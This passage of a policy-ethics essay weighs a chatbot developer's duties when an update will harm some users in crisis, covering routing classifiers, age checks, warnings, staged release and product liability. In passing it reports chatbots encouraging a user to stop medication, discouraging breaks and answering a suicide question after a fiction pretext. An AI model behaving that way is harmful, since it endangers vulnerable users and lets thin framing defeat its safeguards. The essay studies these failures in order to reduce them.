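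The disagreement remains even when a repair is coming. If the repair will take ten weeks, releasing the update now would cause about one additional serious injury among people in crisis and prevent about four elsewhere. Someone who adds up injuries would release the update now and repair it later, while someone who thinks the developer must be able to justify the release to each user would wait. The person who waits would have to explain the delay to the roughly four people whom better medical answers would have spared serious injury.

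## What changes morally once the developer knows

The update in the invented example would injure the same number of people if the developer had never tested it. Most people would still think worse of a company that released it knowing about the bad crisis replies than of one that didn't know. Part of the difference is blame, since we judge people by what they knew and cared about as well as by what they caused. But knowledge can also change what a company ought to do, because a company can only avoid a harm it has some reason to expect.

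### Near-certainty that someone will be hurt

The developer expects the update to cause about 5 additional serious injuries a year among people in crisis. If the injuries are independent, the chance of at least one in the first year is more than 99%. Someone that sure his actions would injure his neighbor would need an extraordinary excuse.

Large companies are often this sure that they will harm someone. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the law professor Kenneth Simons separates *individualized knowledge*, that an act will harm a particular person, from *statistical knowledge*, that an activity will harm someone. A company that builds enough skyscrapers knows that some workers will die, and a carmaker knows that people will die in its cars. Neither the law nor most people treat these companies as having killed knowingly if they took reasonable care.

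This leniency makes sense because near-certainty can come from size alone. If a service with 10,000 weekly users, instead of 10 million, released the same update, it would have about a 1 in 190 chance of causing at least one additional injury in a year. A person in crisis would face the same risk with either service, so it would be odd to condemn only the larger one. Judging by near-certainty would also let the large company improve its moral position by splitting into a thousand small ones.

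But besides large numbers, the builder's defense depends on the skyscraper being worth having and impossible to put up without some danger. Suppose a drinks company learns that one bottle in a batch of a million contains poison. Nobody can say who will buy it, and each buyer's risk is only 1 in a million, yet selling the batch would be monstrous, because the company could destroy the batch at modest cost and the poison does nobody any good.

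The update has something in common with both cases. The developer knows how the update fails and in which conversations, much as the drinks company knows about the poison, but the update also prevents injuries. The developer can therefore use the builder's defense only if it has taken precautions as seriously as a good builder does. But construction workers usually know their work is dangerous and are paid for it, while a person in crisis may not know the chatbot is risky.

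The defense weakens further as the risk falls on fewer people. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, would count near-certain harm as intentional only if the victim is a particular person or belongs to a small group in a confined area. Chatbot users are scattered, but the size of each person's risk seems to matter more morally than where they live. If the same 10,000 people were in crisis all year, the developer would know that the update would injure about five people on a list it could in principle write down. That is much closer to knowing which individuals will be harmed than anything a carmaker knows about its future customers.

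### Foreseen harm and intended harm

A developer may say that it never meant to hurt anyone. This has some weight under the *doctrine of double effect*. According to the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause serious harm as a side effect of pursuing something good, even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. Thomas Aquinas used the idea to defend killing in self-defense. The usual modern example compares a bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale with one who bombs a military target knowing that just as many civilians nearby will die. Supporters condemn the first and may permit the second.

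The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists four traditional conditions and suggests a fifth, that the person try to minimize the harm.

| Condition | The update |
|---|---|
| The act itself is good or at least neutral | Met, since improving medical answers is good |
| The person does not intend the harm | Met, if the developer would be glad to see nobody hurt |
| The harm is not the means to the good result | Met, since medical answers don't improve because people in crisis get hurt |
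| The good result is important enough to make up for the harm | Arguably met, with 21 injuries prevented and 5 caused |
| The person tries to minimize the harm and considers less harmful options | Met only if the developer looked hard for a way to keep the old crisis replies |

The third condition is harder to meet for some other features. Suppose a company makes its chatbot warmer because attached users return more often, and some of them return because they have become dependent on it. Their dependence is then part of how the release achieves its goal, even if nobody at the company wants to harm them. OpenAI's aim of increasing daily users by 5% doesn't show that it reasoned this way, since people also return to a product because it is useful.

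The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a broader version of this condition. He thought harm needs more justification when someone deliberately involves the victims in a plan that depends on their involvement, even if the harm itself does nothing to advance the plan. A developer that put people in crisis on the new version to learn how often it failed would be using them this way. The medical benefits of an ordinary release, by contrast, do not depend on people in crisis using it. On Quinn's view, the developer has a moral reason, as well as the statistical one, to test the update on past conversations first.

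Under the doctrine of double effect, the absence of intent has never been a complete excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor, who may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine even if the doctor intends only to relieve the pain. The benefit has to be in proportion to the harm. In the Catholic tradition, this depends, among other things, on how bad the harm is, how certain it is and how far it depends on the act. A warmer tone would fail this test if it led to serious injuries, even if the developer sincerely regretted them.

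Even a proportionate benefit does not excuse harm the developer could reasonably avoid. One traditional formulation of the doctrine of double effect requires people to achieve the good result without the bad one if they can. The political philosopher Michael Walzer went further in 1977, arguing that people who foresee causing harm must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce that harm.

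Suppose the developer could keep the old crisis replies, but only in a version that cut dangerous medical errors to 5,000 a week instead of 4,000. This version would lead to 36.4 serious injuries a year, the same number as the update. Someone who only added up injuries would have no preference, but under Walzer's requirement the developer should choose this version because it would not make anyone less safe than before. The choice is harder if the alternative cuts errors only to 6,000 a week. Compared with the update, it would spare about 5 people in crisis each year, but medical errors would injure about 10 more people. Since the developer foresees injuries either way, the duty to minimize harm does not clearly favor the old crisis replies.

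The developer has a much weaker excuse if preventing the injuries would only cost money. If keeping the old crisis replies alongside the new medical answers cost $2 million a year, or 20 cents per user, the company would be paying about $385,000 for each serious injury it prevented. A company willing to pay $1 million in compensation for each injury could hardly call that cost unreasonable.

Some philosophers, especially those who judge acts only by their consequences, deny that the difference between intended and foreseen harm matters. Others doubt that we can apply it neutrally. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who approves a profitable program, knowing that it will affect the environment but not caring. When the program harmed the environment, 82% said the chairman had done so intentionally, compared with 23% when it helped. People seem to call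 a side effect intentional partly because they disapprove of it, so someone who says a developer "meant" to harm vulnerable users may be judging the release wrong without giving a reason.

### Recklessness and negligence

A person is *reckless* if they consciously take an unjustified risk, and *negligent* if they are unaware of a risk that a reasonable person in their position would have noticed and guarded against. Negligence can also cover people who notice a risk but respond carelessly. Because recklessness requires an unjustified risk, a developer who knows that an update will hurt people is not reckless to release it if it is the best available option and prevents enough harm to justify the risk.

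A developer can also be reckless without being sure that its system has become more harmful. Suppose it has not tested the crisis replies but thinks there is a 10% chance that their failure rate has risen from 2% to 10%, which would cause about 42 more serious injuries a year. The expected harm is then about 4 injuries a year, nearly as much as in the original example. Replaying a few thousand past conversations would show whether the rate had risen, so a developer that skipped this test to launch a week sooner would be reckless, even though the rate has most likely not risen.

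Negligence is harder to judge because it depends on what people should have noticed. In early 2025, more than a year after Østergaard's warning about delusions, OpenAI's investigators were still not searching for signs of distress. That does not prove negligence, because in 2023 the danger was a psychiatrist's hypothesis, and a company with hundreds of millions of users receives many warnings that come to nothing. But a reasonable company can check a plausible warning about grave harm before anyone has proved it, particularly when a first check only requires reading some conversations.

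### Whether named people have a stronger claim

Most harm from a release falls on *statistical victims*, people nobody can pick out beforehand. *Identified victims* are people someone can pick out in time to help. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) describes how people are more inclined to help those known to be at high risk than those who will suffer similar harm but remain unidentified. As a result, societies tend to favor treatment over prevention.

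A standard example is a miner trapped underground. Suppose a rescue is his only hope and has a 90% chance of saving him. Spending the same money on tunnel safety would lower the risk of death for each of 10,000 miners by 1 in 2,000, saving five lives on average. Many people would rescue the trapped man.

One defense of rescuing the trapped miner instead of making the tunnels safer is that he stands to gain far more than any other miner. His chance of survival would rise by 90 percentage points, and each of theirs by 0.05 points. This defense compares claims ex ante, and it has the same weakness here as in Frick's vaccine cases. Without the safer tunnels, five miners will probably die. Each will lose as much as the trapped man would, and by then we will know who they are too.

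The comparison also doesn't show that being identified matters in itself. The trapped miner's claim is strong because he is in great danger and others can get him out. Firefighters who hear someone shouting in a burning building have just as strong a reason to go in whether or not they know who it is. A company that knows every user's name has no special duty to those whose risk is tiny.

Another defense of rescuing the trapped man appeals to fairness. Without help, he has no chance of escaping harm, while the other miners have some, so rescuing him spreads chances more evenly. This is a reason to consider how people's chances differ, but it doesn't justify ignoring how many will die.

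*How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue* (2015) argues that contractualism cannot justify a general duty to put rescue first. It considers solidarity a more promising basis, though one with its own problems. A community that leaves a man to die when it could reach him may damage the trust that holds it together. A company's tie to its customers is weaker, but it still matters when the company has invited people to confide in its product.

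People's tendency to favor a named person is weak evidence that names carry moral weight, because it can disappear or reverse with the setup. *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making* found that identifying a single person had no effect or a negative one in two out of three experiments on allocating vaccines. Identifying a group had a more consistent positive effect. Participants' emotional resistance helped explain the negative effects.

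The better view is that a developer owes an identified user more mainly because it can do more for that user. It may therefore owe more even to a user whose name it doesn't know. If a classifier detects that somebody is becoming manic, for example, the developer can send that conversation to a safer model without any employee knowing who the person is.

### A warning about one user

A woman might write to the chatbot service to say that her brother has stopped taking his medication for bipolar disorder because the chatbot agreed that he no longer needed it.

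Before the letter, he was one of 10,000 people in crisis that week, whose average risk of serious injury from a bad reply was 1 in 33,000. Now the company has reason to think he has already received a bad reply. The average risk after a bad reply is 1 in 1,000, and his is probably much higher because he has acted on the reply. The company can also help him in particular, for instance by having a trained employee read the conversation and moving his account to a safer version. If it does nothing and he gets hurt, it cannot defend itself by saying that every large product harms a few people.

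The company should still allow for the possibility that the letter is mistaken or malicious. A controlling relative or former partner might invent a crisis to cut somebody off, so the first response should be quick and easy to reverse. More careful replies would barely inconvenience a healthy user, but locking him out of his account could harm him. The company can also thank the sister and tell her how to get urgent help without revealing what her brother wrote.

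The letter is also evidence about other users, so the company should look for the same pattern elsewhere. If it repaired only the accounts of people named in complaints, it would protect those with attentive relatives and leave the most isolated users exposed. If one bad reply in 20 led to a complaint, the invented service would receive about 15 letters a week, and the other 285 bad replies would produce none. The company has separate duties to answer the letters and to repair the system, and doing one well doesn't excuse neglecting the other.

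### First release and continuation

Before release, the developer can only forecast how many people the system will hurt, but afterward it can see what happens to them. It might find, for instance, that the update had reached its break-even point of one serious injury per 250 bad replies. If the original estimate was reasonable, this discovery wouldn't make the release wrong, but the developer could no longer use that estimate to defend *knowing continuation*, keeping a system in use after learning that it harms some of its users. Waymo's position changed similarly between August 2025, when it released faulty software, and November, when it had a list of illegal passes from the school district.

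A chatbot company may also be able to do more after release than a carmaker, which has to persuade owners to bring their cars in for repair. The chatbot company produces every reply on its own computers and can often restore an earlier version within days. Because the company supplies each new bad reply itself, keeping the chatbot running is more like releasing it again every day than like allowing events to take their course, which many philosophers consider easier to justify than causing harm.

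The main moral difference between keeping a system available and releasing it for the first time is that users already rely on it. They may have arranged their work around it, stopped looking for a therapist or become attached to it. Taking it away can leave them worse off than if they had never started using it, and a company that encouraged them to rely on it shares responsibility for that harm. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, many users protested that they had lost something important to them.

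Withdrawing a system can itself cause harm, which the developer should estimate like any other harm. In the invented example, going back to the old version would cause more injuries than it prevented. Fixing or replacing a physical product can also be dangerous. Guidant, which made implanted heart defibrillators, gave the risk of replacement surgery as a reason for not telling patients about a rare fault.

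Users' reliance on a system is a weaker argument for keeping it running when that reliance is part of the harm. If a chatbot has made some users unhealthily dependent, the company can't cite their dependence as a reason to run it indefinitely, because that argument would be stronger the more the product had harmed them. Their attachment is a reason for the company to give notice, reduce use gradually and help them find other support. It also gives the company no reason to let new users start.

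### Whether testing makes a company look guiltier

Suppose two companies, Careful and Careless, release the same update. Careful tests how the system replies to people in crisis, finds that the failure rate has risen from 2% to 3%, and releases the update because it halves dangerous medical errors. Careless never tests those replies. At each company, the update injures about 5 more people in crisis a year, but the public can accuse only Careful of having known. If knowledge always increases guilt, Careful would be less guilty if it had not run the test.

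This incentive exists in practice. Courts can add punitive damages when a company knowingly disregards people's safety, and the Ford Pinto case made many companies afraid of what their own documents might reveal.

The most direct reply is that ignorance can be blameworthy. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He does not know about the danger because he has failed to keep up with his medical journal. At the bedside he is doing his best, but he is at fault for not knowing better. Careless is in a similar position if it had reason to expect trouble in crisis conversations and could easily have tested for it.

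Smith's case leaves open whether the doctor is to blame for the blindness itself or only for neglecting his reading, as many doctors do without causing harm. Michael Zimmerman, another philosopher, argues that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if their ignorance resulted from something they did while believing it was wrong. On that view, Careless may escape blame if the danger never occurred to anyone there. That seems too generous to a company, which, unlike a person, can assign someone to think of such dangers. A large company that gives nobody the job has usually chosen to spend its money elsewhere.

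Careless also took a larger risk than Careful. Suppose it relies on an ordinary one-week trial and sees one bad reply among 50 people in crisis. That result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 9%. At that rate, the update would cause about 36 additional serious injuries a year among people in crisis, more than the 21 it prevents elsewhere. Careful had reason to think the harm it accepted was smaller than the benefit, but Careless did not, and it was lucky that its update turned out the same as Careful's.

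A company that avoids a test because it fears the result is worse still. It suspects a problem, which is enough to make it reckless, and it has given up the chance to fix that problem. There is little reason to judge it more leniently than a company that ran the test and ignored the result.

None of this excuses Careful if it does nothing with what it learns. It can send crisis conversations to the old model, warn clinicians, watch for injuries and set money aside for compensation. If it does none of this, its users get nothing from the testing, and it has passed up choices that Careless never knew it had. Outsiders should blame Careful for failing to act, not for measuring the harm. The same applies to the GPT-5.1 card. Critics could object to the drop in OpenAI's scores only because OpenAI ran the tests and published the results, so the fair complaint is that it gave no adequate reason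 for accepting the lower scores.

A duty to test has limits, because no company can investigate every possible failure in every group. A developer has the strongest reason to look when the possible harm is grave, when somebody has given a credible warning, or when the product has so many users that even a rare failure will happen every week. A hobbyist with 50 users can reasonably skip a study that needs thousands of crisis conversations, but a service with 10 million users can't, since it already has those conversations and the study would cost very little per user.

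## Options between full release and no release

A developer with an update like the one in the invented example has several options between releasing it to everyone and holding it back. It can repair the failure, send some conversations to another model, restrict who can use what, bring in human help, warn people, release in stages, or wait. It should try these in roughly that order, because a good repair takes little away from users, while most of the later options leave some of the failure in place or remove something useful.

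### Repairing the failure

A developer can fix a failure by retraining the model or by changing its instructions. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, does both for conversations about suicide and self-harm. In training, it rewards Claude for appropriate replies, which it defines using people's feedback and its own view of how Claude should behave. Its app also gives Claude a *system prompt*, instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Changing these instructions is quicker than retraining, but they don't reach people who use the model through another company's product.

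Anthropic's tests from late 2025 suggest that newer training helped a great deal.

| Share of appropriate replies on suicide and self-harm | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages that show clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations that an older model had begun | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Testing only single messages would have shown almost no progress, because the older model already handled nearly all of them well. Anthropic ran the tests without the system prompt, so the gains came from the models themselves. Anthropic also designed the tests, and they don't measure what happened to any user.

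Fixing the failure may make the product less pleasant for other users. Anthropic gave its models old conversations in which Claude might have been too agreeable, and checked whether they changed course. Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time and Haiku 4.5 37%, though many of the conversations may have needed no correction because Anthropic had not selected them for bad replies. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, found that this could feel excessive, and reduced it in Opus. It interprets the results as a trade-off between warmth and flattery.

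Fixes also tend to be narrow. After companies had worked on suicide prevention, Common Sense Media still found systematic failures on mania, psychosis and eating disorders.

A later model can also undo a repair. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, did worse than earlier models in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. Anthropic reported that changes to its app's system prompt had largely fixed this. Opus 5, released in July, did about as well as its predecessor on tests that included users' wellbeing, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports mixed results. Across all kinds of harmful request, the model gave bad replies to single messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and the system prompt again helped.

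It is hard to see a trend in these cards. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports scores of 94% for that model and 64% for Opus 4.6 on long conversations about self-harm. Opus 4.5 had scored 86%. The summary links Mythos Preview's improvement to updated graders, so some of the difference may come from changes in scoring.

In *LLMs and mental health*, Garcia, Chua and Brah doubt that better training is enough, because a reply that suits most people can mean something else to a person in crisis. They cite the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. According to the suit, ChatGPT first responded to his question with crisis resources, but answered it once he said he was developing a character. A novelist might ask the same question for a good reason. A developer could train the model to stay cautious when someone turns to fiction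 just after talking about suicide, but it would then refuse novelists more often.

### Sending some conversations to a safer model

If a repair isn't ready, the developer can keep the old model running for the people it serves better. A small model called a *classifier* scans conversations for signs of a crisis and sends users who may be in one to the old version.

Suppose the invented service has a classifier that catches 80% of people in crisis and sends them to the old version. Each week, the 8,000 people it catches get 160 bad replies from the old version, and the 2,000 it misses get 60 from the update. The total is 220 bad replies, compared with 300 under full release, so the update causes about 1 extra serious injury a year among people in crisis instead of about 5.

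The classifier also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990,000 users, it reroutes about 99,900 people a week who are not in crisis, and only about 7% of the people it flags are in crisis. Everyone it reroutes gets the old medical answers for that week, which leads to about 0.2 more serious injuries a year. Routing still prevents far more harm than it causes, and lowers the service's total from 36.4 serious injuries a year to about 32.5.

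It also largely answers the objection of someone who expects to spend one week a year in crisis, because it keeps their yearly risk about the same as before the update.

The developer can make the classifier more or less sensitive. Two further invented settings show what it would gain and lose.

| Setting | People in crisis caught | Other users wrongly flagged per week | Share of flagged users in crisis | Extra injuries in crisis per year | Extra injuries from old medical answers per year |
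|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 9,990 (0.1%) | 33% | 2.6 | 0.03 |
| Middle | 80% | 99,900 (1%) | 7% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Loose | 95% | 499,500 (5%) | 2% | 0.3 | 1.1 |

Moving from the middle setting to the loose one prevents about 0.8 injuries among people in crisis but adds about 0.8 elsewhere, so there is no overall benefit. If the service could reroute single replies instead of whole accounts, most of the harm in the last column would disappear and the loose setting would be better than the middle one.

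The right setting also depends on what happens to the people the classifier flags. Most would hardly notice being switched to last month's model. But if the service locked flagged accounts, the middle setting would lock out about twelve healthy users for every person in crisis. A developer should therefore use a sensitive classifier for mild responses and require much stronger evidence for drastic ones.

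False alarms are more likely to affect the same people repeatedly, such as nurses, crime writers and the recently bereaved, than to occur at random. Routing can therefore create another small group, made up of people the service repeatedly treats as ill. If false alarms did occur at random, about 41% of users would get at least one in a year.

These figures assume that the people the classifier misses are no more likely than others to get a bad reply. That is optimistic, because unusual language may confuse both the classifier and the chatbot. If the 2,000 people it misses account for half of the additional bad replies, the update still causes 2.6 extra injuries a year. The 80% catch rate is plausible, since the classifier in the Ash audit caught at most 85% of the risky conversations the audit found.

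### Restricting by age, setting or feature

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented personas, adopted an unusually broad restriction. On October 29, 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25 (Fortune, 2025). Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit in steps. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists the ban as in force from November 25.

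Character.AI said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to Futurism. If long conversations are themselves the danger, withdrawing open-ended chat might remove it, but filtering harmful content won't. The ban depends on knowing who is under 18, though, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports questions about how the company would verify ages. It is also unclear whether the ban helped teenagers, since some may have moved to another chatbot. Those who had grown attached to a character got less than four weeks' notice.

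Anthropic bars everyone under 18 from its Claude app. Users confirm their age when they sign up, and the company disables an account if it establishes that the user is a minor, for example after they mention their age in a conversation. This works best on teenagers who are honest about their age, and it gives all teenagers a reason to hide their age from a chatbot that could otherwise take it into account.

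OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates a user's age from how long the account has existed, when the user is active, how they use ChatGPT and what age they have given. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to the more protective version, which since August 2026 has been ChatGPT for Teens. Adults can leave that version by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity verification company.

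OpenAI gave no error rates in that post. The Wall Street Journal reported the best available figure, that the system at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, that rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that the system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

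Age detection can also make the opposite error and treat adults as teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in teen mode and saw the age check as an invasion of privacy. The article gives no error rate, but ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so misclassifying 1% of the adults among them would affect about 9 million people.

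*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a test by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. Over a week, testers used accounts registered to adults to send about 1,000 messages mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved them to teen mode, even after they wrote repeatedly that they were 13. The testers were adults, and ChatGPT may have inferred this from their hours and habits, so the test can't be used to estimate an error rate. Still, a system that ignores a stated age is missing the easiest cases.

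A developer can also restrict a system to certain settings. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Everybody can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Similarly, a company could offer a mental health feature only through clinics, so that a professional could step in when it failed. People who can't get into a clinic would go without it.

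### The harm that exclusion does

Safeguards can sometimes harm people, as the US program for the drug clozapine showed. Doctors generally consider clozapine the most effective drug for schizophrenia, and it has lowered the risk of suicide more than other antipsychotics, according to The Medical Letter. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a sharp fall in certain white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. Regular blood tests help doctors catch neutropenia early.

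In 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began requiring those tests to be reported before the drug could be supplied. Doctors, pharmacies and patients all had to enroll in a program, and pharmacies had to check a patient's enrollment and blood results before dispensing the drug. Psychiatric News (2025) reports that the program sometimes caused life-threatening interruptions in treatment for the patients it was meant to protect from a rare blood disorder.

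The FDA (2025) ended the program on June 13, 2025, after reviewing 20 years of data. It found that the risk of neutropenia was highest in the first months of treatment and never reached zero, but that doctors now understood the danger much better than when clozapine came on the market in 1989. Its outside advisers thought blood tests should continue but compulsory reporting was no longer necessary. The FDA still recommends the tests and kept its most prominent warning on the label. The American Society of Clinical Psychopharmacology noted that doctors could now base decisions on each patient's welfare.

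The FDA expected access to improve, but it gave no count of the patients whom the program had kept from treatment. It relied partly on what patients and caregivers told its advisers. Chatbot users rarely have a doctor who can take over when a company removes a safeguard. The case is therefore only a limited guide for developers, but they should still count the people a safeguard shuts out as well as those it protects, and check from time to time whether a lighter one would be enough.

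Suppose 200,000 users of the invented service have a diagnosis that makes a crisis more likely, and that they include all 10,000 people in crisis in any given week. Banning them would prevent all 15.6 serious injuries a year from bad replies. But 95% of them are well in any given week, and all 200,000 would lose medical answers, help with work and whatever else they use the chatbot for. In return, each would avoid an average yearly risk of such an injury of about 1 in 12,800, which many would reasonably prefer to accept.

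Banning everyone with the diagnosis would discriminate against disabled people, because it would treat them all as unable to use an ordinary product when only a few are ill at any moment. Routing users based on their conversations is fairer, since it affects people only while they seem to be in trouble.

Identifying vulnerable users involves surveillance. The service has to scan everybody's messages to find the few that suggest a crisis, and age checks may require a photograph. Somebody who notices that the chatbot changes whenever they mention despair may stop mentioning it, especially if they already feel stigmatized. They would then get less help, and the classifier would have less information. A developer can reduce these problems by letting a crisis flag expire after a few days, keeping it away from advertisers and staff who don't need it, and telling users how to challenge it.

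### Adding human help

Most large chatbots try to direct people in crisis to someone who can help. When Anthropic's classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, the Claude app shows a banner with helplines and other services from ThroughLine, a company whose network covers more than 170 countries. If the classifier is wrong, the banner barely inconveniences the user.

Other features contact a person directly. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one for adults. The user names a friend, relative or caregiver, who has a week to accept. If ChatGPT later detects a serious risk of self-harm, it tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then aim to review the conversation within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a short message that leaves out what the user wrote. OpenAI cites research that social connection protects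 against suicide. This research makes the feature promising but doesn't show that the alerts work.

There is more evidence about teenagers. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports tests from before and after the teen version of ChatGPT launched in August. Three psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, and testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

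| Share of replies that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

For depression, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% between the two rounds. Teen mode may not have caused the decline, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model. But a developer that sends vulnerable users to a special version needs to test that version as thoroughly as the main one, rather than assume it is safer because of its label.

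The alerts to parents were even less reliable. Testers talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but Common Sense Media had linked some of the accounts for longer. Four alerts did arrive in tests that ran for weeks, one of them three days after the first serious disclosure.

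More sensitive alerts would also carry risks. One of the simulated teenagers had an abusive father, and alerting him could have put her in danger. Adults can choose their own contact, but the most isolated have nobody to name, and someone already in crisis is unlikely to set the feature up. Parental controls have a similar gap. Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* points out that most parents don't understand or adopt them.

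Human review is also expensive. If staff at the invented service spent five minutes on each of the roughly 108,000 people its classifier flags every week, the service would need about 225 full-time reviewers. It could afford to review only the most alarming cases, so some people in danger would get only a banner.

### Why warnings do least for people in crisis

A warning is easy for the developer to add because it leaves the user to avoid the harm. The user has to notice it, believe that it applies to them and be able to act on it, and a crisis makes all of this harder. Someone who is becoming manic may see no need for caution, and someone with a paranoid delusion may think the warning is part of a plot against them. A lonely person may understand the danger and still use the system because they have no one else to talk to late at night.

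In the invented example, if one person in ten heeded a warning and stayed away from the chatbot while in crisis, bad replies would still cause about 14 injuries a year, down from 15.6. Some of those people would also miss a reply that would have helped them.

The wording of a teen mode's replies can make it less helpful. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's teen mode gave replies about mental health that were half as long as before but harder to read, with the reading level rising from about eighth grade to tenth grade. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources in 27 of 30 replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the psychiatrists thought none of those prompts called for them. Teenagers who see such messages constantly may stop reading them.

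The chatbot can also contradict its own warnings. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promises reminders to take breaks and cues that ChatGPT is an AI. But when a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

Warnings do more good when they reach someone who is well. Clozapine's warning is useful because a doctor reads it and can order a blood test. A chatbot developer could likewise tell clinicians, families and companies that build on its model how the model fails and what to look for. This would be worth doing even where the law doesn't require it, but it doesn't replace the earlier options. Carmakers found that warnings weren't enough when they relied on drivers to read airbag labels.

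### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer starts with a few users, usually picked at random, and adds more if nothing goes wrong. The first stage is very safe, because giving the invented update to 1% of users would cause only about one extra serious injury among people in crisis every 19 years. But it would include too few people in crisis to show soon whether the replies they receive had got worse, so a first month without apparent problems would be a poor reason to give the update to everyone else.

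Garcia and colleagues propose expanding access by level of risk instead. A therapy chatbot might start with people who have mild anxiety and move on to more serious conditions only under continued oversight that includes people from outside the company. This protects those most at risk while the developer learns, but success with mild anxiety is weak evidence of how the chatbot will perform for people with psychosis, so the developer needs new tests at each step. This approach also makes the sickest people wait longest, including any who have no other help.

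A company can also choose its first users for their expertise. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The developer of a mental health chatbot could release it first to clinicians who try to make it fail.

A developer should also keep people in crisis out of live experiments whenever it can detect the crisis. In one of Common Sense Media's simulated conversations, the user had gone four days without sleep and was hearing voices when ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies they preferred.

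### When to delay

Delay protects people from the new system's failures, but it also withholds the system from everyone it would have helped. In the invented example, once routing is in place, delaying the update by a week prevents only about 0.02 serious injuries among people in crisis and allows about 0.4 from medical errors. The developer should therefore release the update with routing and keep working on a repair.

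The answer changes if the developer doesn't know how bad the crisis replies are, because a week's delay to test them is then well worth it. If, as considered earlier, there is a 10% chance that their failure rate has jumped to 10%, the delay would allow at most 0.4 additional injuries. If the rate really has jumped, releasing the update would cause about 21 more injuries a year than it prevented, so the test prevents about 2 on average if the problem would otherwise go unnoticed for a year.

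Delay is also easier to defend when other people lose only convenience or enjoyment. OpenAI had planned an "adult mode" that would allow erotic chats. Its advisory council on well-being unanimously opposed the plan, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely in March 2026, and it still appears to be on hold. Android Authority reports that the company wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment first. Waiting was the right decision, because adults lost only some entertainment and the age check had let through 12% of minors, so a launch could have exposed millions of children.

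A developer should delay a release when three conditions hold: the failure could cause serious harm that current safeguards wouldn't reduce enough, a specific piece of work could repair the failure or show how large it is, and the delay would cause less harm to everyone else than it prevents. The developer should set a deadline for that work and decide in advance what result would allow the release. If the work doesn't produce that result by then, the developer should either release a restricted version or cancel the release, because people who could benefit shouldn't have to wait indefinitely for a repair that may never come.

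## What the law expects of a developer who knows

An American chatbot developer does not usually need approval to release an update that it knows will hurt a few users. Courts judge the decision afterward, when an injured person or a bereaved family sues. The European Union also regulates some systems before release, and a few American states now have rules for companion chatbots.

### Design defects

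Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, but courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product "not reasonably safe". Courts apply a *risk-benefit test*, considering how likely and how severe the harm was, what the alternative would have cost, and what other users would have lost.

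Under a comment on section 2, courts should judge whether an alternative is reasonable by looking at the product's overall safety. They should reject an alternative that would have prevented the plaintiff's harm if it creates other dangers at least as great. Most of the case in the invented example would depend on this comparison.

| Design | Serious injuries per year | A reasonable alternative to the update? |
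|---|---|---|
| The update for everyone | 36.4 | – |
| The old version for everyone | 52.0 | Probably not, since it is more dangerous overall |
| The update, with a classifier sending people to the old version | About 32.5 | Probably, if the classifier was available at a reasonable cost |
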